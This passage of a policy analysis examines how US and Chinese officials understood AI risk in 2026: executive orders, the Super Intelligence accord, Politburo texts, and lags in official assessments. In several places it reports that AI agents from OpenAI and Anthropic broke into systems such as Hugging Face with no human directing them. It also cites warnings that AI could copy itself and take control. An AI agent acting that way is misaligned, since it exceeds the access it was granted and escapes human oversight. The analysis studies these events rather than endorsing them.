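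The clearest statement about risk in January 2026 came from the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In his AI strategy that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably pursue what their users want. Hegseth had evidently heard of this problem and decided to accept it. He may have been wrong about which risk was larger, but he was making a judgement about priorities rather than acting out of ignorance.

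### From Mythos to a secret review

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed how good Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws. The government needed to learn about this dangerous capability from a company it was already fighting in court. According to Klare, Anthropic had insisted in February that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts.

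CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to understand what the model could do to their industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei on 17 April. The White House called the talks productive. Asked about the meeting, Trump said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)). He may have meant only that nobody had told him about that meeting, but his answer suggests that his staff were running the response. Britain's AISI also tested the model.

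By early May officials were discussing safety tests for new models. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) says the plan followed Britain's approach, with officials reviewing models before release. One of the two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said a related framework was being developed before Mythos came out. Under that framework, the Pentagon would test AI systems for use by federal, state and local government. Mythos probably made an existing project more urgent.

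Officials then disagreed about how fast to move. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that Bessent was privately alarmed by the slow progress and thought a top White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough. The White House had delayed the order again the day before. Trump said he had called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and others in the technology industry.

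Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

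Industry had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes. If time horizons double every four months, a developer that waits 30 days falls behind by about a quarter of a doubling:

2^(30/120) ≈ 1.19

A rival that did not wait could therefore release a model with a horizon about 19% longer, or about 68% longer if the wait were 90 days. These numbers are rough, since a developer can keep working during a review, but they show why companies cared about the length of the wait and why a voluntary scheme might lose participants if one company skipped it.

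The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, hours before a scheduled briefing by officials (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The framework was still confidential in the second week of September, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Some of the secrecy may be justified, because a published cyber benchmark would reveal to attackers which abilities the government fears most. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reviewers understand what they are reviewing.

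The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it was required to form under the order to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Officials were therefore willing to use compulsion in a particular case while promising not to do so as a general rule.

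### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked. The main testing provisions compare as follows.

| Directive | Dangers it covered | Compulsory for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Yes, they had to report their own test results |
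| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious autonomous behaviour, automated AI development | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | No |

This looks like a partial change of belief within one administration between January and June 2026. Officials who had spent a year removing obstacles for AI companies now wanted to see models before release. Bessent's alarm is the best evidence, because he expressed it in private and it put him at odds with colleagues. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about banks. Part of the change was therefore that Bessent and Wiles had gained influence. Sacks no longer held his post, though he could still telephone the president.

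Officials also learned a narrow lesson. They had strong evidence that one model could find dangerous flaws in software, and they built a process to address that danger. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift of focus from "safety", such as whether a model follows human values, to "security", such as protecting systems from attack. The order's section on crime illustrates the difference by directing prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes" AI to break into computers. That wording implies that a person is directing the model, but nobody was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face six weeks later.

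Some of the officials' reasons for keeping the order light were good. Defenders also need powerful models, and the order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, who wrote that China might be closer to its own Mythos than many policymakers hoped. If so, reviews of American models gain little time, but that is a better argument for repairing software quickly than for making the reviews optional.

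### The June memorandum: literacy and control

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The new memorandum predicts that AI will be among the most transformative national security technologies in American history and calls for agencies to have the most advanced models "without delay". The Department of War had already reached agreements in May with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

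One provision gave the intelligence chief and the Secretary of War 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement a curriculum that keeps relevant staff literate in "the current AI frontier", including its capabilities and limitations. This requirement suggests that the drafters suspected a gap in what staff knew. They also wanted a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on. The security practitioners surveyed that summer complained of the same gap in knowledge.

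The memorandum requires yearly reviews of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and of other guidance, which shows an awareness that AI changes quickly. A year is still a long time. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between reviews. Reviewing military rules every four months would hardly be practical, so it would be more sensible to write rules that tighten or loosen when a model passes a stated test.

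In the memorandum, "control" covers two different concerns. The memorandum calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and for research on making them more reliable and steerable. It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter a system the military depends on. This second requirement surely reflects the dispute with Anthropic. It protects commanders from a supplier that disagrees with them about the use of force, but not from a model that misbehaves by itself. It could even make that problem worse if the developer finds a dangerous fault and has to wait for permission to fix it.

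Readers disagreed about whether the memorandum was cautious. Klare takes its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance as signs of restraint. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought it removed guardrails and gave only "lip service" to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Klare is right that the text contains restraints, but Biden's memorandum had also asked for testing, so the restraints are new only compared with Trump's earlier directives.

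### September 2026: guardrails, an accord and a new name

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", The Straits Times reported. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

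Trump's "hoax" claim was false if he meant that the break-ins never happened, because the companies whose agents carried them out had disclosed them. If he meant that forecasts of human extinction are exaggerated, he was taking one side of a real dispute. His government's actions fit the second reading better. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, but he also pointed to American work on testing models and coordinating cyber defence (Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*).

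On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". The accord was the first of these documents to directly address what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that summer. It is not clear whose understanding it reflects, because House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

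The accord is voluntary and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. When a reporter asked why technology leaders could be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The companies' own leaders had been less reassuring that month. Outside audits would have been a better answer, because they avoid relying on anyone's character, provided the auditors are competent and can publish what they find.

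The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". In the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, he states that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This is a poor account of the history, because current systems do not exceed what the field's founders imagined. The four scientists who proposed its founding workshop in 1955 conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they listed self-improvement among their topics.

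The order gives the new term the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2020 federal law, which arguably includes a program that recommends films. The order therefore isn't evidence that the administration believes superintelligence has arrived. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The main drawback is confusion, because a federal report on the risks of "Super Intelligence" may now be about chatbots in a benefits office, while Senator Sanders uses nearly the same word for something he wants to ban.

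The administration may still define the term more fully. Kratsios had until late November to propose a legal definition that reflects the new capabilities, but the order does not specify whether he has to publish it, and only Congress could put it into law (Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026)). Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but the order has no penalties and places no duties on private citizens.

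Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. He put Jay Clayton in charge, who has been director of national intelligence since August and earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director. Neither the NSA's director, who decides which models the June order covers, nor the head of CAISI is a member, though Clayton can presumably call on both.

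Clayton had earlier said that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it" (Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*). This is more balanced than the president's talk of a hoax. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play in managing them.

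## What Chinese leadership documents show

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, hardly ever speaks about AI in public without a prepared text, whereas Donald Trump improvises many of his remarks about it, which at least show what he thinks at the time. To study the Chinese leadership, outsiders mostly have to rely on summaries of party meetings, Central Committee decisions, and plans from the State Council, China's cabinet. These documents are good evidence of what the leaders want officials to do about AI, but much weaker evidence of what any one leader believes, because committees write them and nobody publishes the discussions.

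### How the texts are made

The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, has held a study session about every six weeks under Xi, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An expert usually lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a summary of the speech, but not the lecture or the discussion.

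The lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi. According to an anonymous analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit Xi's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said that his lecture took more than three months to prepare. Lecturers may go through as many as three dress rehearsals. The Chinese summaries include no follow-up questions like those in a congressional hearing.

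Decisions of the Central Committee also take months. For its full meeting, or plenum, in October 2026, the Politburo set the agenda in July and sent a draft forward in September, as Global Times' *20th CPC Central Committee starts fifth plenary session* (2026) reports. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) counts 162 full members and 117 alternates at the meeting. A text that hundreds of people must accept after months of drafting can hardly keep up with new models. (The subject that October was party discipline, so the meeting is no guide to how much the leaders care about AI.)

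Officials treat the final wording of leadership documents as instructions. After the April 2025 study session on AI, provincial leaders quickly declared their agreement in public, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. This responsiveness makes it hard to interpret the absence of a term like AGI. If Xi called for AGI, dozens of cities might start AGI projects within weeks, and he could want to avoid that even if he thought AGI was close.

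The documents are also hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for "AI safety" may refer to losing control of a model, a data leak or forbidden political content. When Xi says chips and software should be *kekong*, "controllable", he means that China should not depend on foreign suppliers for them, but when he applies the word to AI itself, he seems to mean that people should be able to direct it.

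### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo first studied AI on 31 October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, with a lecture by Peking University professor Gao Wen. In the summary, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi says AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along. He wanted China to have the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and listed uses from elder care to policing. The summary gives little space to danger, mainly a call to analyse potential risks and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi also told leading officials to "assiduously study the leading edge of science and technology", which suggests he thought many of them did not know enough about it.

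The second session was on 25 April 2025. In the years between, the Politburo studied many other subjects, including World Trade Organization rules, new energy technology and border defence, according to *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list of sessions on the party newspaper's website, 人民网. ChinaTalk points out that the 2025 session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT, and that the 2018 session came about as long after AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It misdates the match to November 2016, but the comparison holds with the correct date of March 2016, which puts the 2018 session 31 months after the match and the 2025 session 29 months after ChatGPT. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the leaders surely hear about AI in other ways. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that winter is a likelier trigger for the 2025 session, since three months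 of preparation from January would end in April.

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured this time. According to CSET's translation, Xi said that China must "face disparities head-on" and named advanced chips and basic software as the technologies to master. He wanted AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

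Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about what this showed. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who testified to the Senate in 2024, noticed how little had changed since 2018. The summary did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, and Zheng's field is computer vision, not the kind of AI that was booming. Toner did not conclude that the leaders were unaware of the newer models, since Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, focused more on the passage on risk, which he called Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far.

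The passage was longer and more specific than the one in 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, say that no Chinese leader had called AI's risks "unprecedented" before. But Xi used the same adjective for AI's opportunities in the same sentence, so he may have chosen it partly for the parallel. Wagner and Zhou also note that he named no particular danger. He might have meant mass unemployment or an AI that escapes control.

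Singer's other evidence is weaker and rests on one phrase. He thought Xi had borrowed the idea of a "global public good" from a statement on AI safety by Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk objects that Xi said "international", not "global", and that he meant the benefits of spreading AI to poorer countries, while the scientists meant preventing disasters. CSET's translation supports the objection.

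The choice of lecturers is also inconclusive. ChinaTalk likens them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two scientists who warn about AI, partly because Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword, but the same article reports that he listed giving machines self-awareness and emotions among the field's great challenges, which is not an obvious goal for someone mainly worried about control.

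### Plenum decisions and AI Plus

In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a long decision on reform that included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in Wagner and Zhou's translation. The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The leaders evidently considered AI hazardous enough to supervise, but the placement suggests they saw a hazard that inspectors can manage rather than one that might threaten humanity. By spring 2025, ChinaTalk could find few substantive results from the call.

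An earlier text is better evidence that the leaders had noticed frontier models. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, a Politburo meeting on the economy called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and for guarding against risks. This phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe ChatGPT. The leaders had therefore heard that general models mattered, but the phrase doesn't show whether they had AGI in mind.

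The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was much more concrete. It aimed for the use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The plan also called for better foundation models, and its mention of agents filled one of the gaps Toner had noticed in April. But its headline targets measure how widely people use AI, so a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

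In October 2025 the Fourth Plenum approved recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). The recommendations call on China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. They also repeat, almost word for word, Xi's April line about AI leading a paradigm shift in scientific research and his list of laws and ethical rules to improve. The party turns speeches into policy through this kind of repetition, so four documents with the same sentence are not four independent pieces of evidence about what the leaders think.

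The wording was still much the same in the summer of 2026. On 8 July Xi told a gathering of scientists that the situation "urges people on, and presses them too", according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*. He listed AI's notable features as reliance on data, the connection of everything, cooperation between people and machines, and the merging of fields. His 2018 list included the last two and also "autonomous operation", which was missing from the quoted 2026 list at a time when AI agents were becoming much more capable. A speechwriter may have cut the phrase only for length, but an official who learned about AI from such lists would have very little idea of what changed between the two speeches.

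On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. It called for officials to "deeply implement" AI Plus and improve AI governance, in a sentence that also covered infrastructure and basic research (Global Times' *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026)). The lack of any mention of the break-in is at most slight evidence that it had not alarmed the Politburo, because the meeting was about the economy.

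### The safety framework and loss of control

Chinese experts have written far more openly about loss of control in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and a revised version in September 2025. The first version already warned that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. The revision made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

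The framework shows that people inside the Chinese state knew the main arguments about uncontrolled AI almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also evidence against one witness's suspicion, expressed to a House committee in June 2025, that nobody in China was discussing such risks.

It is less clear how much of that knowledge reached senior leaders. The framework is non-binding guidance, and its list of dangers is long. Wagner and Zhou write that China's regulations focus mainly on political content, privacy and bias, although standards bodies and security experts increasingly discuss existential threats. A senior leader may have studied the pages on loss of control, or may have approved a policy of "safety" without opening the document. According to ChinaTalk, the language of Xi's April speech resembles papers from the China AI Safety and Development Association,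 which had proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". If the resemblance is not a coincidence, some of the experts' thinking did reach Xi, but without the alarming language.

### The 2026 dialogue with Washington

Diplomatic meetings also give Chinese leaders a reason to state a position, and the other government publishes its own account. When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

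Beijing's version kept the words "artificial intelligence". Asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term (Global Times, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

Beijing declined Washington's new name for AI but expressed no view on future machines, so its refusal is not evidence that China doubts superintelligence is possible. The two governments' accounts of what they wanted to discuss, and of what their presidents agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, are more informative.

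| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| What to discuss | Uncontrollable agents; cyber and biological weapons abilities reaching non-state groups; testing models before release | AI's risks and benefits |
| Human control | People involved in any military decision that AI makes; no AI autonomy in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |

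The American entries come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* gives his list of dangers, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his speech on testing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account of the Shenzhen meeting and Xinhua's, which doesn't mention military decisions. In November 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a wider military promise would be new. Bessent may have described the promise accurately, or he may have presented a general remark as a specific commitment.

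At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is less ambiguous than the word "controllable", which he used in earlier speeches. But China had used almost the same phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so he was probably not reacting to the break-ins of summer 2026.

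The incident channel could eventually produce better evidence of what Beijing understands. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country might trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. A detailed Chinese proposal for that threshold would show more than another statement about human control.

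### An industrial tool, or quiet concern about AGI

Most readers of these texts take one of two views. The first is that the leaders see AI mainly as an industrial technology, like electricity or the internet, that will make China richer once it spreads through the economy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in DigiChina's forum that China thinks it can win the competition with America by adopting AI, without racing to what she calls "elusive" AGI. The AI Plus targets and the heavy emphasis on applications since 2018 fit her view well.

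The other view is that the leaders take AGI seriously but say little about it. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a research centre, thought that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safety mechanisms. ChinaTalk found the evidence ambiguous. It noted that the plans to coordinate computing power and share data resemble a government's preparations for a push towards general intelligence. But a government that wanted AI in every factory would need much of the same infrastructure.

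Silence is such poor evidence here because both views predict it. Suppose someone starts out thinking them equally likely, and expects official texts to avoid AGI 90% of the time if the leaders see an industrial tool and 80% of the time if they are quietly serious about AGI. After reading a text that avoids AGI, the probability that they are quietly serious should be:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

Many speeches with the same wording would barely change the estimate further. An order to keep China's strongest models secret would be more informative. If the chance of such an order is 5% on the industrial view and 30% on the other, the same calculation gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why one action that requires a sacrifice can be stronger evidence than many speeches.

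So far, Xi has publicly favored openness over secrecy in AI. He has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A leader who expected the next models to decide the balance of power, or to be very dangerous, would probably hesitate to release them openly. But publishing models helps a country that is behind win users abroad, so a leader could support it now and stop once China caught up.

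The allocation of chips would be another good test of whether Chinese leaders believe AGI is near. American export controls have made chips scarce in China, and a government that expected AGI soon would have reason to direct many of them to one or two very large training projects. A government that mainly wanted wider use of AI would spread them among companies that run existing models. Rules would also be evidence, particularly if Beijing required developers to test models for loss of control before release. Few of these decisions are fully public, but they are harder to disguise than beliefs.

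The fullest evidence would be the lectures themselves and the leaders' questions. DigiChina has translated the text of an AI lecture that Tan Tieniu, another computer vision specialist, gave to the standing committee of China's legislature (Tan, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Nothing similar is public for the Politburo, although the party journal *Qiushi* sometimes prints fuller versions of Xi's speeches months or years later.

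For now, the industrial view explains the published plans better, and it probably describes what most Chinese officials are working on. But Xi hasn't necessarily dismissed AGI. He could believe that spreading AI through the economy is the best policy whether or not AGI arrives, because the factories, engineers and data would be useful either way. Trump expressed the opposite emphasis the day after the Shenzhen meeting, saying "Whoever wins SI wins", according to CBS News as relayed in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That sounds more like a belief in a decisive race than anything Xi has said in public, though neither man has explained what winning would mean.

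## How late official assessments record new capabilities

Democratic governments publish dated assessments of AI. Anyone can compare those dates with the history of the technology, which makes it easier to tell when officials learned what new models could do. Outsiders cannot tell this about members of the Politburo. The assessment lag is the time between the first public evidence of a new capability and its first appearance in an official assessment.

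The lag has two parts. Writers stop taking in new evidence on some cut-off date, so a capability first has to wait for the next cut-off. Then the document has to be finished, reviewed and published, which takes a further p months. If cut-offs come every T months and new capabilities appear at random times, the wait averages half of T:

average lag = T/2 + p

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough of these assessments. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Writing for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), ended on 5 December 2024, and it came out in January 2025. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on evidence published before December 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety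 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

If an official assessment has an evidence cut-off every 12 months and takes two more months to produce, it should record a new capability eight months late on average and 14 months late at most. The newest evidence in the latest edition should also be eight months old, on average, when an official opens it. If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold in eight months and about elevenfold in 14.

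### Eight capabilities and their dates

The International AI Safety Report's chair and two lead writers acknowledge this problem in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), and explain why they began to publish shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management (*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)).

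The table dates seven capabilities by their earliest record in these editions and updates, and one by AISI's own test. Another official document may have mentioned a capability sooner, so each lag, measured from the starting date shown, is an upper limit.

| Capability | First public evidence | Official record | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers from more computing at the time of use ("reasoning" models) | September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview | January 2025 | 4 months |
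| Large gains on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning | December 2024, OpenAI's o3 | January 2025, in a late note | About 1 month |
| Agents that plan, write, test and fix code | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | October 2025 | 4 to 11 months |
| Possible help for novices with biological weapons, which a developer could not rule out | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | October 2025 | 5 months |
| Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
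| Software tasks of more than two hours, with 50% success | August 2025, GPT-5 | October 2025 | 2 months |
| An intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work | November 2025, reported by Anthropic | February 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Completion of AISI's simulated network attack | April 2026 | April 2026, AISI's own test | None |

The median lag is about three months, much shorter than the eight months a yearly report would produce. Most of the improvement comes from the October update, which recorded four of the eight capabilities. Without it, the Olympiad result would have gone unrecorded for more than six months, until the next full edition, instead of three.

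The o3 row shows how quickly an official document can record a new capability. OpenAI announced the model's results after the experts had finished writing, so Bengio added a chair's note of about a page. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He also said there was no public information about the model's real-world capabilities, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

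### Assessments that are hard to date

Other official documents don't fit the table, mostly because they were not meant to record what models could do. The clearest case is the final report of the House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI, chaired by Jay Obernolte and co-chaired by Ted Lieu. The task force had 12 members from each party and published the 273-page report on 17 December 2024, about ten months after it began. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarises the report's 15 chapters, which cover subjects such as farming, health care, copyright, small business and energy. The report's overview of the technology is in an appendix.

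The task force's summary mentions neither reasoning models nor agents, though this does not prove that members ignored them. The chapter list suggests that they asked how each part of government and the economy should respond to AI, and the answers can stay useful as models change. To illustrate how much electricity AI needs, the energy chapter used the figure for training GPT-4, a model that was then 21 months old. This was a reasonable choice because the figure was available, but readers could learn little from it about the needs of newer models such as o3, which OpenAI announced within days of the report's publication.

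The American intelligence agencies released the 2026 edition of their annual threat assessment on 18 March, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment, which covers AI's use in combat and its economic importance but omits disinformation. The omission was probably deliberate. It can't be a lag, because AI-made propaganda was already well known by March 2026, and the International AI Safety Report had just listed confirmed cases of its use in influence operations.

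The public threat assessment is also a poor guide to when the agencies learned something, because they write classified reports as well. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos a few weeks after the public edition appeared, so the next edition that could mention it would come out in about March 2027. The Treasury Secretary was already meeting bankers about the model in April 2026.

The Congressional Research Service mainly summarises what others have found, so its reports record new capabilities slightly later than its sources do. The Government Accountability Office, which also works for Congress, can run tests, as it did for Senator Hassan. But it usually starts work when a member requests it or a law requires it, so the date of its findings depends partly on when Congress asks for them.

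### Where the months go

Much of the production time is due to the number of people who have to read a draft. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Specialists read the early drafts, then a consolidated draft went to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments. Two months from the evidence cut-off to publication is quick for that process. The interim edition took six months from commission to publication (Bengio, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*), though its writers were also starting from scratch.

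A figure can become outdated in as little as two months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks lasting just over two hours. Five days earlier, METR had published a revised table that put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Part of the difference came from METR's new set of tasks, and the rest, a factor of about 1.5, came from a better model. Later in February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

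The summary at the front of that edition could also mislead a hurried reader. It puts the length of coding tasks that agents "can now reliably complete" at about half an hour, apparently based on an 80% success rate. The October update had put it at over two hours, based on a 50% success rate. Both figures are correct, but a minister's aide who compared them without checking the success rates would conclude that AI had become much worse over the winter.

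A report that synthesises research also has to wait for that research, and the wait is longest for questions that need human subjects. Bengio and colleagues point out that studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons had small samples and quickly became outdated as models improved. An industry body had helped to fund a larger study, but there were no results to cite by the cut-off. Shen Zhou Hong's randomised trial, published in 2026, tested models from the middle of 2025. A committee that insists on peer-reviewed evidence must also wait for journals to publish it, and by then the model studied may no longer be in use.

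The table measures delay from the date the public learns of a capability, so it leaves out the delay caused by lack of access to unreleased models. Companies test a model for weeks or months before they announce it. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use internally and have not released. If a developer's staff see a new ability in January and announce it in April, an assessment published in May has a lag of one month by the usual definition, but it comes four months after the staff first saw the ability.

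### Bodies that test models themselves

Governments can avoid most of these delays by running the tests themselves. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May. It estimated that the model's abilities were about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's agreement because the model was public.

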